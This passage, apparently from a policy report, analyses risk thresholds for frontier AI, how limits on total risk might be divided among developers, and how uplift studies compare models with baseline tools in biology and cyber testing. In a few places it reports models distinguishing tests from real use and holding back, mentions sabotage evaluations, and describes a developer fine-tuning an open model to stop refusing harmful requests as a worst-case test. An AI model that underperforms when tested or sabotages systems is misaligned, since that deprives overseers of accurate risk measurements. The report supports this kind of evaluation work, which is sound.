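However, a risk threshold does not necessarily limit total risk. The paper's example is that the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage must not *increase* by more than a set number of percentage points. A regulator that adopted this wording would still have to choose a baseline. To limit total risk, it would have to set a maximum likelihood, whatever the cause of the damage.

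*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers regulators the most legitimate actors to set the limits. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe how this could work. Developers would model the ways a source of danger could lead to harm and estimate how likely and severe each would be. Independent experts would audit the models. Before certifying a system for deployment, regulators would compare the results with predefined limits on the risk society tolerates. Touzet and colleagues leave it to policymakers to set those limits.

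*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts the lack of definitions for acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The committee says that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide what risk is acceptable. Under the EU code, by contrast, each signatory sets its own acceptance criteria.

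Even a government limit may apply to each developer separately, so total risk could still rise gradually. A developer's risk model would show this only if it included what people can do with other developers' models.

### Hazard levels set by government

Governments could instead sort models by how dangerous they are and require safeguards for each class. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy proposal, would have NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would be based on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The agencies would test them against real incidents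 and publish them within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would then check whether each model's safeguards match its level.

A laboratory's biosafety level depends on what it handles, not on how careful other laboratories are. If the agencies defined AI levels in the same way, a developer could not use a rival's release to justify weaker safeguards. The agencies would have to avoid phrases such as "beyond existing tools", which would tie the levels to a baseline that moves as new tools are released.

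Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) also moves away from comparison. It calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and graduated limits on AI systems that do AI research autonomously. It also suggests that governments could restrict access to resources such as computing power if other capabilities became too consequential for companies to control alone. Microsoft's February 2025 safety framework judged a model by its uplift over currently available tools. A legal limit on a capability would apply even if other companies' models already had it.

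Several other American proposals would take the decision away from companies. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) would apply such standards to each developer's framework and have government examiners check compliance. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, describes a bill that would require each very large developer to retain a licensed independent verifier to assess whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

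These rules would judge each developer or model separately, which is simpler than limiting total risk but leaves the total without a limit. Ten models at the same hazard level would each need the same safeguards as a single model, even though the risks that remain after safeguards can add up. The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours doesn't cap the total either. At that rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would expect one such failure every 20 years, and if it flew twice as much, it would expect one every ten years without breaking the limit.

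### Can anyone estimate the total?

The main objection to limits on total risk is that nobody can yet reliably estimate the risk of rare catastrophes. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantitative modelling, acknowledge that data are sparse and that a few extreme outcomes may account for much of the harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a review of a proposed federal framework, finds that there are not yet methods for evaluating severe risks or metrics for loss of control.

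*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* accepts the objection and recommends an indirect use. A company or regulator would first set a limit on risk, then work out what level of capability would exceed it, and rely mainly on the resulting capability threshold. With invented numbers, suppose that society accepts a 0.1% yearly chance of a certain biological attack by novices. The chance is roughly

people who try each year × share who get a workable plan × chance that a workable plan leads to an attack

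If 20 people try each year, and a workable plan leads to an attack one time in 2,000, then up to 10% of them can have a workable plan before the yearly chance of an attack exceeds 0.1%. A model would therefore cross the capability threshold if, together with everything else available, it gave more than 10% of novices a workable plan, and checking this would not require a baseline.

The uncertainty remains, though. If the first and third figures could each independently be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the yearly chance could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.004% and 2.6%. The permitted share of novices with a workable plan could be as low as 0.4%, or no limit might be needed. Someone who wanted a lenient threshold could get one by choosing figures within the plausible range. The paper lists this incentive to produce low estimates among the arguments against risk thresholds,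 and concludes that for now thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

Estimates of marginal risk can run into the same problem. An experiment may show that a new model raises the share of novices with a workable plan from 10% to 20%. To estimate how much this adds to the chance of an attack, an analyst needs the same two uncertain figures. The central estimates give an increase of 0.1 percentage points, but it could again be anywhere from 0.004 to 2.6. Comparisons are easier only when they are limited to test results. To judge whether an increase is acceptable, a regulator has to estimate the absolute risk or decide without knowing it.

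The risk of loss of control is even harder to estimate, because there is no count of past attempts to start from. In a letter that the British prime minister read from during a debate, the country's AI Security Institute called it "highly uncertain" how far the use of AI to build more capable AI will go (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A numerical ceiling on this risk would be mostly guesswork.

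Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilistic estimates with firm requirements that certain events never happen. They recommend the same mixture for AI, but firm guarantees are difficult because even developers can't fully explain how current models work. Limits on capability, such as those Microsoft proposes, may be the nearest substitute. A government can enforce these limits using test results, though tests may miss some abilities.

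### Dividing a shared limit

Even if the estimates were good, a limit on total risk would have to be divided among developers, and there is no neutral way to do that. The three-developer example gives four different answers.

| How a developer's contribution is measured | Each developer's figure, in percentage points | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the other two | 2.88 each | 8.64 |
| As if it were the only developer | 72 each | 216 |
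| In order of arrival | 72, 14.4 and 2.88 | 89.28 |
| Averaged over every possible order of arrival | 29.76 each | 89.28 |

Only the last two add up to the real total. Counting in order of arrival treats identical developers very differently and rewards whoever comes last. The average, which game theorists call the Shapley value, treats them equally, but to calculate it the regulator has to know the risk from every possible combination of developers. With five developers there are 32 combinations, including the one with none, and with ten there are 1,024. A regulator would struggle to estimate so many risks when even a single estimate is doubtful.

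Simpler rules have other problems. If five developers share an allowance of one percentage point equally, each gets 0.2 points. When a sixth arrives, each share falls to about 0.17, and companies that were using their full share no longer comply. Governments could auction the shares, as some do with carbon dioxide permits, but the richest developer could then buy most of the allowance. Limiting how much risk each developer may add per year stops companies from splitting one large step into many small ones, but it still lets the total grow faster as more companies join.

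Downloadable models make any division of the limit harder to maintain. A company can free a closed model's share by withdrawing the model, but once people have downloaded a model, its share is used up permanently. Some of the risk also comes from developers outside the government's reach. *Guardrails for growth* notes that most of the advanced models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction.

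A foreign downloadable model could push total risk above a British limit by itself. If the government blocked every later model, it would stop some that add almost no risk, without bringing the total back under the limit. If it allowed those models because they add so little, it would be judging them by marginal risk again. The government might do better to keep the safeguards that each hazard level requires and reduce the risk elsewhere. Better screening of DNA orders, for example, would lower the chance that a workable plan leads to an attack, whichever model supplied the plan. The government could then use a limit on total risk to decide when to spend more on defences, as well as when to restrict developers.

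### What disclosed baselines would add

A regulator that tracks total risk would still benefit from knowing developers' baselines, provided that reports give the results for both the model and the baseline tools. Suppose a developer reports that its model adds one percentage point to the share of novices who get a workable plan. If the share rose from 2% to 3%, it is still well below the 10% limit in the earlier example. If it rose from 30% to 31%, it exceeded the limit before the model existed. In that case, the result for the baseline tools is the more important finding, though the developer may regard it as background.

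The date and the list of tools show the regulator when the share passed 10% and which models were available then. They also show whether increases in different reports overlap, so the regulator does not count the same increase twice.

Developers' tests can supply only one of the three figures in the calculation. A regulator would need help from police and intelligence agencies to estimate the number of people who try, and from specialists in biosecurity and public health to estimate the chance that a plan leads to an attack.

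## Whether laboratories can measure against the same baseline

Disclosure rules, common baselines and limits on total risk all depend on tests of what people and models can do. Two AI companies can use the same baseline today by giving their comparison groups the same tools. Keeping that baseline unchanged for several years is much harder, because search engines, volunteers and the availability of older models all change. For some kinds of autonomous behaviour, nobody has found a good comparison.

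### How an uplift study works

In an uplift study, researchers recruit volunteers and assign them to groups at random, so that the groups are likely to be about equally skilled. One group can use the model, while the comparison group works without it. The tools the comparison group can use are the baseline. Everyone gets the same task and the same amount of time. Graders score the work, ideally without knowing who had the model.

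The word "uplift" implies that the model helps. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using it as its main label, partly because the evidence does not always show an improvement.

In the following invented example, each group has 20 volunteers. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% success rate means odds of 0.25 and a 50% rate means odds of 1.

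| Tools of the comparison group | Comparison group succeeds | New model's group succeeds | Absolute gain | Ratio of success rates | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 of 20 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 30 points | 2.5 | 4 |
| Internet and an older chatbot | 8 of 20 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 points | 1.25 | 1.5 |

People with the new model do equally well in both rows, but giving the comparison group an older chatbot cuts the absolute gain by two thirds.

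A company could correctly describe the first row as a gain of 30 percentage points, a 2.5-fold increase or a fourfold increase in the odds. The absolute gain is the most useful for estimating risk because, unlike a ratio, it shows that 30 more people would succeed out of every 100 who try.

Small gains are also harder to detect. Researchers would need about 40 people per group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference in the first comparison, and about 390 per group in the second. A company that adopts a newer baseline without enlarging its studies is therefore more likely to report "no significant uplift", even if its model is just as dangerous as before.

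### Novices in a real laboratory

Early studies, including RAND's and OpenAI's in 2024, mostly tested written plans and searches for information. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real biology laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The volunteers worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, and the graders did not know who had used AI.

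The main result was that four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models could have had any effect from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

The study was too small to settle the question because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Their other results suggest a modest benefit from models. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, with its largest lead in growing cells (69% against 55%, just short of statistical significance). When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.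 They warn against treating these results as a worst case, and much stronger models have appeared since.

The comparison group is the most encouraging part of the study for a common baseline, because it shows that testing people with "the internet without AI" was still achievable in 2025, at least with close supervision. The researchers supplied the computers and blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. In exit surveys, only four of the group's 76 people reported using AI, each in a quarter of the sessions or fewer, and excluding them did not change the study's conclusions.

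The other group's tools were less stable because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial and the volunteers could switch to them. The result therefore can't be attributed to any one model.

### Novices at a computer

On-screen tests have shown much larger gains. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology questions and coding problems. Ten had no science background and alternated between working with and without AI models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and mostly did one task each, either with or without models. Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them.

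In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models were about 3.5 times as accurate as novices without them, a large gain of 12 percentage points. The paper describes them as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On one virology test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts without them. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so people could gain more by learning to use them better.

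The one exception among the eight sets of tasks shows how much the baseline can matter. On a long virology exercise, both groups received the scientific paper that described the key method. The comparison group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%, which is not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage, because nobody had to find the paper. If so, one well-chosen document helped the comparison group about as much as a chatbot would have. But this explanation remains uncertain, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

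Both studies compared mid-2025 models with internet access from which the researchers had tried to exclude AI. One found no clear effect on finishing the laboratory work, while the other found a large effect on answering questions. A regulator that wanted comparable figures would therefore have to standardise the task as well as the baseline.

### Anthropic's trials

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic said it chose the internet as the baseline because the model's usefulness should be measured against the most easily accessible alternative. For many people in 2026, that alternative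 is another chatbot, so the same reasoning now supports a different baseline.

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it measures uplift in biology and chemistry relative to "tools available in 2023". One of its trials asked biologists with doctoral-level training to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Six people had only the internet, ten also had the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6, and did significantly better than the internet-only group.

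None of these groups reproduced the stated baseline. The internet-only group lacked the chatbots of 2023 but could read everything that had appeared online since. The missing chatbots would make its performance worse than a true 2023 baseline, and the newer web pages would make it better. The trial can't show which effect was larger.

In an earlier trial, ten people with Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, averaged 5.6 failures. The Mythos Preview group averaged 1.3 fewer failures than the Opus 4.5 group and 2.3 fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, so, surprisingly, the gain looks larger when the newer model is the baseline. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours of work over four days instead of three, which may have helped, but with only ten people per group the difference could also be due to chance. A series of small trials under slightly different conditions is poor evidence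 of how risk has grown from one model to the next.

For Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June, Anthropic ran a chemistry trial in which seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. It reported a significant benefit, but one unusually good or bad chemist could have greatly changed the internet-only group's average. In a separate, defensive exercise on protecting a crop, each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. The teams finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. Nobody did the work without AI to check this estimated baseline. Such estimates take little effort, but they depend on people who remember how long the work used to take.

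In a similar exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, every team had the model, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without it. Anthropic also asked experts to rate the model's help from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert), a comparison each expert had to imagine. Two of the three chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed that the model was unlikely to have reached Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but criticised the reliance on so few experts.

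Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. This makes sense if the question is whether a model adds to what Anthropic has already released. It also means that some models are released without being newly measured against the tools of 2023.

### OpenAI's test of its open-weight models

Uplift studies with people are slow and expensive, so developers more often compare models' own test scores. Before releasing its downloadable gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model to stop refusing harmful requests, then to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

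OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with two kinds of baseline. The first was its own closed model o3 with the safeguards removed. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, and the modified gpt-oss scored lower than o3 overall, so it should be below the threshold too. This argument is quick to make, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier judgement about o3, much as a medical device cleared by comparison with an older device can share that device's flaws.

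The second baseline was the open-weight models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. The modified gpt-oss matched or slightly outscored them on most of OpenAI's biology tests and clearly outscored them on one. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 percentage points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not advance the frontier much, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two separate questions: whether attackers could bring the model up to the High threshold, and whether its release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do.

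Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This probably makes gpt-oss appear to add more risk than it does. The baseline also changed while they were working, because Kimi K2 and Qwen3 came out after SecureBio had finished its tests. The outside comparison does not include those two models.

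OpenAI tested hacking with puzzles from security competitions and five simulated computer networks. It had no human baseline, but expected that a professional could complete all five networks and solve most of the puzzles. It compared the model with o3 instead.

A more recent cyber evaluation shows why a rule would have to define "available". In June 2026, Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5 far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity, but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview, its best previous model. The general public, and so most attackers, could use Opus 4.8 but not Mythos Preview. The size of the measured improvement therefore depends on whether a model closed to the general public counts as available.

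### How the comparison group changes

McCaslin and colleagues discuss two ways in which AI can get into a comparison group: through search engines that now contain it, and through volunteers who use it after hours. Suppose that a share *c* of the comparison group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the people who are allowed to. Then

measured gain = (1 − *c*) × true gain

If the true gain is 30 points and one person in ten breaks the rule, the study will show a gain of 27 points, or 15 if half of them do. Hong and colleagues limited this problem by controlling the computers and the network. Zhang and colleagues told volunteers to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries, and tracked model use on their own platform, but they could not rule out use elsewhere. In a study where people work from home for several weeks, it would be hard to estimate *c*, the share who break the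 rule, even roughly.

Volunteers also bring their own knowledge of AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) expects most studies to recruit college students, who probably already know how to use AI systems. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. This made the groups comparable but left both unlike the public of 2023. If researchers in 2028 give volunteers a chatbot from 2023, those volunteers will probably get more out of it than people did at the time, so the study would slightly understate how much AI has added since 2023.

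Outsiders also lose access to a closed model once its developer withdraws it. They can't test it on new tasks and have only its published scores, which may contain errors. While testing Mythos 5, Anthropic discovered that errors in its software had affected its earlier results for Opus 4.8. The corrections were minor, and Anthropic could make them because it still had the model.

Scores can fall even when a model improves. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, while the older Mythos Preview scored 0.81. Anthropic explained that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned points. Someone who relied on that test alone would conclude that Mythos 5 was slightly less dangerous.

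Models may also behave differently during tests than in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish the two. If a new model holds back in a test and an older one does not, the measured difference between them will be too small, however carefully the researchers chose the baseline.

### Autonomous behaviour

A comparison group shows how people manage without a model. When the model acts alone, researchers can compare it with a person doing the same task, but this works only while people are still better. Anthropic used to test whether its models could do a set of AI research tasks as well as strong human researchers, and treated failure as evidence that the models could not yet speed up AI research dramatically. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, exceeded the best human results on all of these tasks, so the tests no longer provide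 this reassurance.

Anthropic now relies partly on measuring how fast its models have been improving and looking for a sudden acceleration, though it calls this evidence "highly noisy and backward-looking". Mythos Preview improved on its predecessors faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed the gain to factors other than AI's contribution to the research. To test that explanation directly, it would need a second Anthropic with the same staff and computers but no AI assistants. A company could randomly assign some projects to teams without AI, but this would measure those teams' productivity, and Anthropic argues that doubling each person's productivity would not double the pace of progress.

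Human comparisons are even less useful for sabotage. Researchers can test whether a model hides its actions as skilfully as a person, but the risk also depends on whether the model would try and how many copies have access to important systems. Anthropic compares a new model's tendencies with those of its earlier models. It judged Mythos 5 about as well aligned as Opus 4.8 and slightly less so than Mythos Preview. This baseline changes as new models are released, and sabotage has no equivalent of a 2023 baseline that laboratories could use instead.

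### Archived models and several comparison groups

An agency could preserve part of a baseline by keeping old models in working order, together with their software, settings and test instructions. This is easy for open-weight models because anyone can store the files. For closed models, the developer would have to keep the model running for researchers or deposit a secure copy with the agency. An archive would let every developer compare a new model with the same archived model, though it would not preserve the internet of 2023 or the habits of the people who used it.

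Government testers have already shared a set of reference models. In 2024 the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart ran separate tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to NIST, both compared it with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. An agency could likewise keep a dated list of reference models, adding a new one each year and testing it alongside the old ones. Results from different years would then remain comparable even if an old model became unusable, though errors would accumulate over a long series of such comparisons.

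A single study could compare a new model with several baselines. One group could have the internet without AI, a second an archived model from 2023, a third the best downloadable model of the day, and a fourth the new model. Researchers could then report the gain over each baseline without mixing results from different years or tasks. Anthropic's virology trial, which included internet-only and Opus 4.6 groups, was a small version of this design.

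The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. Dividing Hong and colleagues' 153 volunteers among four groups would have left about 38 in each, and even the two larger groups they used were too small. Developers could run the full design regularly for on-screen tasks, which are much cheaper, and share the cost of an occasional large laboratory study. The Frontier Model Forum already helped fund Hong and colleagues' study. Large laboratory studies would need repeating, because *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* warns against treating one result as a lasting baseline for AI systems in general.

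### Reporting standards

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM, their reporting standard, in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers automated tests of chemical and biological ability, and an appendix gives preliminary guidance on uplift studies. Developers who follow it report, among other things,

- the exact version of the model and the safeguards active during the test,
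- the uncertainty of the results and the number of test runs,
- who the people in any human baseline were, and how the researchers recruited them,
- how the human test differed from the model's test, and
- if there was no human baseline, why not, and what comparison they used instead.

The last item suits autonomous behaviour, for which a developer may have no better baseline than an older model or a trend. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. STREAM could supply much of the experimental detail behind the disclosure fields proposed earlier. But it assesses how well developers report a test, not how good the test was, and it does not tell them which baseline to use.

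The checklist by Wei, Paskov and colleagues covers human baselines in more detail. McCaslin and colleagues cite that work when describing a common fault, in which a report claims a model scored "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were. Scoring above the average undergraduate means something very different from scoring above the average virologist.

A comparison with experts can be unfair even when the experts are well described. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 leading specialists on a task that involved modelling and designing genetic sequences. The specialists were told to spend no more than two or three hours on it. The model had a two-hour budget for using its tools and could process one million tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write. The outside review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment estimated from wages and token prices that the humans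 had two to ten times the model's resources. It recommended that Anthropic give the model more resources or show how its score changes with the budget. A model that falls short of the specialists under these conditions might match them with a larger budget, which a determined attacker could pay for.
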